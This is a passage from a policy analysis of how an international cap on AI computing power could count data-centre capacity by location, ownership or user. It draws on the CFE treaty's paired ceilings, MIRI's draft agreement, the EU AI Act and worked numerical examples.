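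A pooled limit on computing power would have the same problem if a member changed sides or new members joined. If the UAE joined a group in which the United States and its allies shared a limit, negotiators would have to decide whether to raise that limit by the UAE's share or leave it unchanged. Raising it would let the group increase its limit by recruiting members, while leaving it unchanged would give existing members a reason to keep newcomers out.

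### National and territorial ceilings

The parties signed the adaptation in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. A White House fact sheet, reproduced by the British disarmament organisation the Acronym Institute, called the old arrangement an "obsolete bloc-to-bloc structure". The adaptation replaced the limits on the two groups with limits on each of the 30 parties.

Every state had a national ceiling on the equipment it owned anywhere in the zone. States with territory in the zone also had a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on their soil, whoever owned them. Aircraft and helicopters had only national ceilings, presumably because they can move between countries within hours.

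| State | National ceiling for tanks | Territorial ceiling for tanks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,812 | None | – |
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Italy | 1,267 | 1,642 | 375 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 | 289 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 | 0 |

The last column shows how many foreign tanks a country could host even if its own army used its whole national ceiling at home. Luxembourg had no tanks but could host 143. The two ceilings were equal in Poland and every other country from the old eastern group, so NATO could station tanks there permanently only if the host kept fewer of its own. This addressed a Russian worry about NATO's expansion without banning foreign forces outright.

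A foreign tank counted toward both its owner's national ceiling and its host's territorial ceiling. This double counting was harmless because the national ceilings limited how many tanks there were in Europe, while the territorial ceilings limited where they could be. Adding the two kinds of ceiling together would therefore give a meaningless number.

The adaptation also strengthened the rule on host consent. A host had to agree explicitly and in advance, and its consent had to remain in effect while the forces stayed. The other permitted grounds for their presence were international law and a UN Security Council resolution.

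### An American brigade in Poland

Suppose the Polish army has 1,700 tanks, all in Poland, and the United States has 1,000 tanks in Europe, including 120 in a brigade based in Germany. The United States now wants to move that brigade to Poland.

The American total stays at 1,000 tanks, well below the national ceiling of 1,812. The number of tanks in Germany falls by 120, and the number in Poland rises to 1,820, 90 above Poland's territorial ceiling. The brigade therefore can't stay permanently unless Poland withdraws or scraps 90 of its own tanks.

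Poland could also raise its territorial ceiling by 90 tanks if another state agreed to lower its own by the same number. Poland could gain up to 150 tanks in this way every five years, and all the parties had to consent to any larger increase. The two states could belong to different groups, which the 1990 treaty had not allowed. Countries on the northern and southern flanks could trade only with one another, so that equipment could not accumulate there.

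The third possibility was to exceed the ceiling temporarily. With Poland's consent, the brigade could come for an exercise or a temporary deployment, as long as the total was no more than 153 tanks above the ceiling. In exceptional circumstances the excess could reach 459 tanks in most countries, but only 153 in those on the flanks. Both numbers came from the 1990 treaty, which had used them for temporary deployments on the flanks.

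| American brigades in Poland | Tanks on Polish soil | Above the ceiling | Under the adapted treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,820 | 90 | Permitted temporarily |
| 2 | 1,940 | 210 | Permitted in exceptional circumstances |
| 4 | 2,180 | 450 | Permitted in exceptional circumstances |
| 5 | 2,300 | 570 | Prohibited |

From the second brigade on, the United States and Poland would have had to explain the excess at a conference of all the parties within seven days, and to report every two months while the excess lasted. The conference couldn't have ordered the brigades to leave.

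The agreement's weak point was that it set no time limit on temporary deployments. An exercise that kept a country above its ceiling for more than 42 days became a temporary deployment. The United States could have rotated brigades through Poland every nine months and called each deployment temporary, while the number of American tanks there stayed about the same.

Some foreign equipment did not count toward a territorial ceiling. Peacekeeping forces with a mandate from the Security Council or the OSCE were exempt, and so were tanks in transit, if they spent no more than 21 days in any one country and 42 days in transit overall. Every item in the zone had to count toward some state's national ceiling, even equipment that a government could not control, for example in a breakaway region. Any party could raise such a case.

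Paired ceilings would answer some of the objections to counting data centres by location or ownership alone. The Indonesian campus from the first section would count toward Japan's national total because its owner is Japanese, and toward Indonesia's territorial total because it is in Indonesia. But neither total would account for the Chinese company that rents the chips. The CFE negotiators did not need to count users separately from owners, because armies usually own the tanks they use.

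### Why the adapted treaty never entered into force

The adaptation needed ratification by all 30 parties, but only Russia and a few other former Soviet states completed it. NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept the promises it had made in Istanbul at the same time, which were to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia. Russia withdrew some forces in the following years, but it kept troops in Moldova's breakaway region of Transnistria against the wishes of the Moldovan government. NATO governments saw this as a test of the new rule on host consent, while Russia maintained that the promises were a separate matter and no reason to delay the treaty.

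The lower house of Russia's parliament complained, in a statement recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were "grey areas" where NATO might station troops and weapons outside the treaty. All three joined NATO in 2004, but the original treaty did not cover them and had no procedure for admitting new members. The adaptation would have let them join the treaty, but only once it was in force. An American tank in Estonia would therefore not have counted toward any limit, although in 1991 the parties had agreed to count Soviet tanks there.

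So both sides had a reason to want the adaptation, but each set a condition that the other would not meet. In the meantime the 1990 treaty continued to apply, with its group limits and lists of countries. On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend its participation after 150 days, and from December it stopped sharing data and receiving inspectors. The United States and its allies kept giving Russia data on their own forces until 2011.

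Russia formally withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and the NATO members that were parties suspended their participation in response. The treaty has not been terminated, but no agreement in force between NATO and Russia limits the number of tanks either may keep in Europe.

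## Proposed AI treaties and training runs spread over several countries

Governments have not negotiated a compute cap, so the most detailed proposals come from researchers. The fullest is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto the coalition's decisions.

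The draft contains no national quotas, so a state could have any number of AI chips as long as inspectors could check how the chips were used. This avoids much of the argument over which country's total should include a data centre, but the drafters still had to decide which government declares a site, who may rent its chips, and what counts as a single training run.

### The limit on training runs

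Article IV would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The run in the first section, which took 10,000 H100s 90 days, was about 31 times this limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using these models, but any further training ("post-training") could not exceed 10²³ operations per run.

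Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to the coalition's technical body in advance and give it access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. The commentary describes this band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article. Smaller runs would need neither a report nor approval. The technical body could permit runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology.

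Each state would be responsible for its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction", a term the draft does not define. If a French company trained a model in Indonesia, both governments could have jurisdiction. This overlap would do little harm, because both can have a duty to stop the run without anyone counting it twice.

### The threshold of 16 H100s

To enforce the limit on runs, the draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100 equivalents to be in a site declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of about 253,000, about 2% of the American threshold for renting to Chinese companies. An undeclared building could hold two standard servers with eight H100s each, but adding a third would require declaring the site.

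Chips belong to the same cluster if any of three conditions applies:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They are networked to work on a job together.

Chips count together if they are in the same building, even if they never exchange data, or if they share a job, even if they are on different continents.

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation:

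| H100 equivalents | Days to 10²² operations | Days to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

Someone with 16 undeclared H100 chips would need two years to complete a prohibited run. But the threshold could quickly become outdated. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about five H100s could do next year what takes 16 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and into training across scattered sites.

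States would have 120 days to find their clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. The list would include each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and network connections. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

The drafters' timetable for finding the chips covers clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years to find the smallest. A state that followed it would probably miss the 120-day deadline.

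### Data centres abroad and states outside the treaty

Suppose Japan joins the treaty and Indonesia does not, and a Japanese company already has 1,000 H100s on Java. Japan has to ensure that all clusters within its "jurisdiction" are in declared sites. If jurisdiction means territory, nobody has to declare the chips on Java. If it also covers Japanese companies abroad, Japan has to declare them, but Indonesia can still keep inspectors out, as the Baltic states could keep inspectors away from Soviet equipment in 1991. The draft doesn't expressly require the company to bring its chips home.

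The draft's rules for new chips are clearer. Sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to states or companies outside the coalition refused. The US and China could also agree to limit the number of AI chips made each year. That limit is the closest the draft comes to a cap on total capacity, but the draft doesn't divide the production among states.

The provisions on rented chips are less consistent. The commentary on chip sales allows non-members to rent chips in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else, and treats a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. Article I might seem to exclude these tenants, because it reserves supervised AI work, and the ownership and operation of the chips for it, for member states. Under the commentary, an Indonesian start-up could rent 500 H100s in Japan even if Indonesia had signed nothing, and its training runs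 would be subject to the same limits as a Japanese company's.

The draft treaty would give inspectors no right to enter sites in non-member states. It encourages members to help find dangerous AI work there but doesn't oblige them to. If members find any, they can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the site. A member that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and either remove the clusters on its territory or make them permanently unusable. Read literally, this would include data centres owned by foreign companies.

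Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips, which would let inspectors in without settling Taiwan's status.

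### Three other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Besides MIRI's draft, three specify numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. In 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil had written a treaty text whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computing.

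| Proposal | Prohibited training run (operations) | Prohibited computing speed | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None listed | 10²² operations, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ per second (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁷ per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ per second (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ operations, or 10¹⁸ per second (1,000 H100s) |

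The H100 figures for the last two proposals are approximate and assume 16-bit numbers. None of the limits in the comparison is a national total.

The speed limits can matter more than the limits on runs. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years if the limit applied to all the training machines combined. If it applied to each site separately, ten sites at the maximum speed could finish in about four months. A cap on speed therefore needs a rule for adding up sites as much as a cap on runs does.

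Koopmanschap and Barten also list the enforcement measures in each proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as would Miotti and colleagues. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want export controls on AI chips, while Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's proposals include a register of where chips are. The comparison lists no restriction on rentals by non-member states in any of the three proposals, and no method of finding hidden data centres in Al Ramiah and colleagues' or Aguirre's.

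These entries are a rough guide. The comparison lists MIRI's draft as restricting non-members' access to cloud computing, although the commentary only mentions a ban as an option. The comparison also has no category for chips that a company owns abroad, so it doesn't show how the other three proposals would treat the Japanese company's chips on Java.

### Adding up one run at three sites

Suppose a company trains one model for ten days at sites in Japan, Indonesia and France. An H100 performs about 8.55 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

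| Site | H100s | Chip-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 600 | 6,000 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Indonesia | 500 | 5,000 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| France | 400 | 4,000 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Total | 1,500 | 15,000 | 1.28 × 10²⁴ |

Each site stays well below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, but the whole run exceeds it by 28 percent. The draft has no explicit rule for adding up sites, but its definition of a training run supports doing so. The definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so operations in Japan and France belong to the same run if they help adjust the same parameters.

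The sites' shares have to be added up in operations, because the sites may run at different speeds. If slow connections cut utilisation in Indonesia to 20 percent, its share would fall to 1.7 × 10²³ operations and the total to 1.03 × 10²⁴, barely above the limit. A limit on runs applies only to this sum, while under national quotas counted by location, each country would add its own share to its national total.

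The technical body would have to add up the operations from each site, because inspectors in Japan would see only the Japanese part. Each report would need to name the run and give only the operations performed at that site. Otherwise the body might mistake one run for three, or count the whole run three times.

If Indonesia were outside the treaty, the body would receive reports from Japan and France totalling 8.6 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit. It would have to discover the Indonesian part in some other way.

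A company could also use the sites one after another. It could train the model in Japan, then copy it to Indonesia and continue there, with no connection between the two groups of chips. Under MIRI's draft, the company might call the second stage post-training, which has its own limit of 10²³ operations. The draft doesn't specify whether several rounds of post-training count together toward that limit. Twenty rounds of 9 × 10²² operations would each be within the limit but would total 1.8 × 10²⁴.

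Inspectors could refuse to approve these rounds of training, but a better rule would be to keep a running total for each model. The total would include all operations used to train the model, from its first training onward, wherever they took place.

### Evidence that the sites worked together

A register of chips and their locations gives an upper limit on how much computing each site could have done, but it can't show what the chips were used for. If the Japanese site had 2,000 H100s, inspectors would need other evidence that 600 of them were used for this model.

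Network connections can show that sites were able to work together, but a slow connection doesn't rule it out. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, or 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. If the three sites exchanged their results only a few times a day, they could use connections far slower than the 25 gigabits per second in MIRI's definition of a cluster. They would still count as one cluster because they shared a job, but inspectors would have to prove from records of the work that they shared it.

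The strongest evidence that separate sites or stages trained the same model comes from checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. MIRI's draft would let the technical body ask for them. If they show that all three sites regularly returned to the same parameters, the sites were almost certainly training one model. The second stage continued the first if training in Indonesia started from the last Japanese checkpoint.

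Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, which might reveal a missing site. If Indonesia refused inspections but its chips sent updates to Japan, the work declared in Japan and France would not be enough to reproduce the Japanese checkpoints. Inspectors would then know that some of the training had happened elsewhere, though not necessarily where or how much.

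An operator might instead claim that its chips were only running finished models. Training with 2025 methods moves much more data between chips than running a model does, so measurements of network traffic and power use could help expose a false claim. The technical body could also limit the connections between chips to make training impractical, or order the chips switched off if it couldn't verify how they were being used.

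A member that suspected an undeclared site in another member state could request an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But both the United States and China would have to approve the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The 24-hour window is also long enough for a site with 10,000 H100s to complete most of a prohibited run.

### Sites too small to see from space

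Counting compute under a treaty depends on knowing that a site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for such a small building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and an entire installation of 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

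Their figure of 10 megawatts relies on a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if they combine images with sales records and informants, but the test did not include sites that somebody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

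MIRI's limit is much easier to break without being detected than higher limits are. A site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days without standing out in satellite images. The same site would need about 32 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations.

Public records make it easier to find out who owns AI chips than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest centres. Negotiators could therefore get a first estimate of each state's total sooner by counting chips by owner than by location.

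### The European Union's threshold

Under the AI Act of 2024, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is in force and applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

The Act counts the cumulative computing used to train a model. All three sites in the example would count in full, and together they would reach about an eighth of the threshold. A company couldn't restart the count by copying the model to another country and continuing to train it there.

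The company must add up the computing it used at all sites and notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission doesn't have to collect reports from three governments, because the company should know how much computing it used at each site. But the Commission depends heavily on the company's honesty, and has no inspectors at a data centre on Java.

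Crossing the EU AI Act's compute threshold brings duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the Act doesn't prohibit larger training runs. It also doesn't normally cover a model that never reaches the EU market, so a company could train one in Paris with 10²⁶ operations and avoid these duties by offering it only in Asia. That scope is reasonable for a law on products sold in Europe, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model would have to apply during training.

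### US–China talks after Shenzhen

MIRI's draft depends on agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues note that the two countries had already agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a new dialogue to meet by November.

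The published agenda for the US-China AI talks in Shenzhen did not include compute limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to talk with Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. The preview of the talks in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentioned testing methods and an alert channel. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls were not up for negotiation. BIS issued its rule on rented computing power just before the American delegation left for Asia.

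President Trump and President Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a Chinese account in which Xi called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

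KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi but gave no details. The guardrails could in principle include a limit on training runs, though nothing published by late November suggests that the two leaders discussed one. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

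The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September that the most practical subjects for the dialogue were warnings about incidents, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state groups. He expected competition over chips and computing power to make wider cooperation difficult.

Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which could affect how a future cap counts capacity. If he enforced this, all their new data centres would be in the United States, and counting them by location or by ownership would give the same result, as it did for missiles under START's ban on foreign bases. How to count the companies' existing sites abroad would still be in dispute. It is unclear how serious the plan is, since BIS had just made it easier for American companies than for their foreign competitors to build in Malaysia and four other countries.

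Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought that Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If American negotiators proposed a cap that didn't count their companies' foreign data centres, Beijing would probably see the same aims in the proposal.

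## One hypothetical cap counted under five rules

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither may have more than 60 units of AI computing power, where one unit is 100,000 H100 equivalents. The states and all figures are fictional.

The biggest cloud companies are based in A, C is A's ally, and D does business with both sides. Together the four states host 110 units, about three-quarters of the world total in January 2026.

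| Where the chips are | Owner | User | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's companies | A's companies | 50 |
| C | A's companies | A's companies | 12 |
| C | C's companies | A's companies | 8 |
| C | C's companies | C's companies | 10 |
| D | D's companies | B's companies | 6 |
| D | A's companies | B's companies | 4 |
| B | B's companies | B's companies | 20 |

All the national counts treat 80 of these units the same way, because their owner and user both come from the state where the chips are. The counts differ only in how they treat the other 30.

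| Counting rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| By ownership | 66 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| By user | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| A and C pooled, by ownership | 84 with C | 20 | – | 6 |
| Paired ceilings: owned / on territory | 66 / 50 | 20 / 20 | 18 / 30 | 6 / 10 |

A complies with the cap of 60 only if negotiators count by location. It is 6 units over if they count by ownership and 10 over if they count by user. If the treaty set both of the paired ceilings at 60, A would be 10 units under the ceiling for capacity on its territory but 6 over the ceiling for capacity it owns. B complies under every rule.

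If A and C had to share a cap of 60, they would exceed it by 24. They would presumably insist on 60 each, or 120 together, which would leave them 36 units below the combined cap. A's companies could then own 102 units as long as C's stayed at 18, unless the treaty also limited each member, as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces did.

A's preference would change if the treaty limited the ratio between the two states instead of their totals. A has 2.5 times as much capacity as B by location, 3.3 times by ownership and only 2.3 times by user. Counting by user gives A its highest national total, but it raises B's total by a larger proportion.

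### Shipping 10 units to an ally

Each state can try to lower its total without giving up computing power. The table starts from the original figures each time.

| Total | Original | A ships 10 units to C | A sells 10 to a firm in C and rents them back | B buys model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by location | 50 | **40** | 50 | 50 |
| A, by ownership | 66 | 66 | **56** | 66 |
| A, by user | 70 | 70 | 70 | **74** |
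| A and C pooled, by ownership | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| A, owned / on territory | 66 / 50 | 66 / **40** | **56** / 50 | 66 / 50 |
| B, by user | 30 | 30 | 30 | **20** |

In the first case, A's companies ship 10 units from home to data centres in C but still own and use them. Counted by location, A's total falls to 40 and C's rises to 40. A already complied with the cap, but it can now add 20 units at home instead of 10.

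An inspector would need to find the same chips in C, by serial number, that A claims to have shipped. Suppose A's companies secretly kept one of the 10 units at home. One in ten of the listed chips would then be missing from C, and an inspector who looked for 29 of them at random would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors could therefore learn a lot from a small sample. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes protecting trade secrets by limiting inspections to the largest clusters and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks.

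Nuclear inspectors check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, and many financial auditors do the same. For a count by location, completeness is harder to check, because sampling can't reveal a data centre that nobody has declared.

Chips might eventually report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. Its weakness is that the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could answer from somewhere else.

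### Selling 10 units and renting them back

A's companies own 12 units in C. If they sell 10 of these to a local firm and rent them back the same day, A's total by ownership falls from 66 to 56 and C's rises from 18 to 28. A now complies with a cap counted by ownership, and with both paired ceilings if they are set at 60, even though its companies still run the same jobs on the same chips.

An inspector could not learn this by visiting the site and would need the sale contract, the lease and the documents that show who ultimately owns the buyer. Some terms would suggest that the sale had transferred little, such as a right for A's company to buy the chips back at a fixed price, or a lease that lasts until the chips are worn out. The treaty could attribute such chips to the seller.

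But chips of the same type are interchangeable, so the companies could avoid a leaseback. C's companies, which use 10 units of their own, could move their work to the 10 units they had just bought and rent their old ones to A's companies. A would still own 56 units and use 70. Inspectors could discover the swap only by comparing all the sales and rentals between the two states.

A could also combine the two methods by shipping 10 units to C and selling them there. A's total would then be 40 by location and 56 by ownership. Only a count by user would still put A over the cap.

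### Buying answers instead of renting chips

B's companies rent all 10 units in D. Suppose they cancel the contracts, the owners run finished models on the chips, and B's companies pay for the answers. When capacity is counted by user, B's total falls from 30 to 20, D's rises from 0 to 6, and A's rises from 70 to 74 because A's companies now use the 4 units they own in D.

B has therefore put A further over the cap. A would object, but counting everyone who buys answers as a user would be impractical.

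B's companies also can no longer use the chips to train their own models, and the owners can cut off the companies' access. But B has lost little if it mainly wanted to use AI.

An inspector would need to know whether the customer could load its own software or only send requests. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also use their records of how much computing a customer used to help tell large-scale training from the running of finished models. Finer distinctions would be harder. If one of A's companies trained a special version of its model on data that B supplied, the records might show a training run but not whom it was for. Heim and colleagues also warn against letting an AI company with its own data centres escape the rules by describing its work as internal use.

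The existing treaty proposals are better suited to a count by location. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, five require reports on how much computing is used, and only two would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

B might not need to buy answers either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that trained models are software and that companies have commercial reasons to spread them widely. If one of A's companies published a model, B could run it on its 20 units at home. B would benefit from computing done in A, but no total would change under any of the rules.

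### Compensation and a promise not to circumvent

Negotiators could leave capacity outside each state's territory uncounted, as SALT did with American aircraft in Europe, and give B a higher cap in return. The size of the increase depends on what B wants compensation for.

| B wants compensation for | Units | B's cap, if A's is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What A's companies own abroad | 16 | 76 |
| What A's companies use abroad | 20 | 80 |
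| What A's companies use abroad, minus what B's use abroad | 10 | 70 |
| What A's companies own abroad and everything C's companies own | 34 | 94 |

B has only 20 units at home, so any of these caps would be of little immediate value to it, and A gives up little at first by compensating B. But if compensation is fixed at 16 units and A's companies double what they own abroad to 32, it covers only half of their holdings. If compensation rises automatically, B's cap depends on the investment plans of A's companies. Andropov's offer to match British and French missiles had the same weakness.

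A promise not to circumvent the cap would need a numerical limit. The treaty could let A's companies own 12 units in C and increase that by 10 percent a year, which would allow 13.2 units after the first year. Shipping 10 more units to C would bring their total to 22, a clear violation.

The sale and leaseback would still be allowed, since A's companies would own only 2 units in C afterwards. Limiting how much capacity they use there wouldn't prevent it either, because their use would stay at 20 units. The clause would also have to restrict sales to firms in C, which would affect a good deal of ordinary trade between allies.

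### A ban on capacity abroad

START banned the parties from basing strategic weapons abroad, so counting by location and counting by ownership gave the same total. A similar ban on data centres would force A's companies to move their 16 foreign units home or sell them.

| After the ban | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location or ownership, if A's companies bring 16 home | 66 | 20 | 18 | 6 |
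| By location or ownership, if they sell 16 abroad | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| By user, in either case, if customers keep renting | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Under such a ban, A's compliance depends on which option its companies choose. Selling would bring A under the cap, and the companies could still rent what they had sold, an arrangement with no equivalent for missiles in another country's silos.

If the treaty also banned renting across borders, and A's companies sold their foreign chips, all three national counts would give 50 units for A, 20 for B, 30 for C and 10 for D. But A's companies would lose the use of 20 units and B's companies the use of 10, and C and D would have to find new domestic customers for those 30 units.

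If B could get new chips, it could replace its 10 with them on its own territory and remain well under the cap. China seems to prefer domestic chips in any case. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 while building up their own chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### An ally's declaration and paired ceilings

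C might refuse to sign a treaty between A and B but be willing to make a declaration, as West Germany did about its Pershing missiles in 1987. It could promise to host no more than 30 units and to let its companies own no more than 18. In the treaty, A would promise not to supply C with chips beyond those limits.

C's declaration would need to list both the amount on its territory and the amount its companies own. Shipping 10 units to C would raise the amount on its territory to 40, while selling its companies 10 units already there would change only the amount they own, from 18 to 28. The swap of old chips for new would also raise the amount they own to 28. C could also use the declaration to admit inspectors.

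Paired ceilings would do the same with binding limits if all four states joined. Suppose each state accepted its present figures as ceilings, so that A could own 66 units and host 50 on its territory, C could own 18 and host 30, and so on. A could still lower its totals by shipping or selling chips to C, but C would then exceed one of its ceilings. The four states together could never own more than 110 units, however often their companies traded them. If C negotiated a territorial ceiling of 35, A's companies could ship at most 5 units there.

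B would probably reject a freeze that left it with 20 units against A's 66, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. B would want ceilings of 60, and A would want to know how quickly B could reach them.

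The treaty would need a third ceiling, for users, of 70 for A and 30 for B to cover the 10 units that B's companies rent in D. But if B's companies then bought answers instead of renting chips, A's total would rise to 74, and A would violate the treaty even though it had built nothing.

### Chips that change jobs in minutes

These solutions come from agreements about weapons, and many researchers doubt that they suit AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance. The usual criticisms are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly and that compliance is hard to verify. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases aren't closely similar, partly because it can show which policies won't work. The ban on capacity abroad is an example, because renting would undo much of its effect.

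Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to count and cap AI as if it were a type of weapon. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then plan a phishing attack with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that an AI model largely wrote this part of the article and that they edited it.

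The argument works well against limits on what people may do with AI. It is weaker against a cap on chips, because chips are a stock that can be counted. A's companies own 66 units whatever they run on them. The argument is stronger against a count by user, because an operator can reassign chips from one customer to another in minutes.

Suppose inspectors counted by user on the first day of each quarter. A's companies could lend 10 units to customers in C for that day, show a total of 60 and take the chips back the next morning. Moving an aircraft carrier out of range takes much longer, and satellites can watch it leave. The remedy is to measure use over the whole quarter. Over 90 days, A's average would be

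70 − 10 × (1 ÷ 90) ≈ 69.9 units

If the treaty capped only average use, a state could use 20 units for half the quarter and 100 for the other half, which could be enough for a very large training run. The treaty would also need to limit peak use, and inspectors would need continuous records that the operator couldn't alter. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring. For now, they see gathering the chips in declared sites as the only feasible alternative to destroying them.

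Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would cheat, and that it wants limits because it is behind. The example gives some support to the second claim, because an equal cap of 60 would let B triple what it owns while A had to give up 6 units. A counting rule can at most make cheating easier to detect. Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny chips and cloud access to China. But enforcing that also requires knowing where chips are, who owns them and who rents them, without Chinese cooperation. They cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

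### Civilian customers

Scrapping tanks weakens a government's army, but if A had to cut its compute use by 10 units, the loss might fall on hospitals, banks or people who use chatbots. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes military and civilian AI as inseparable and concludes that restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible".

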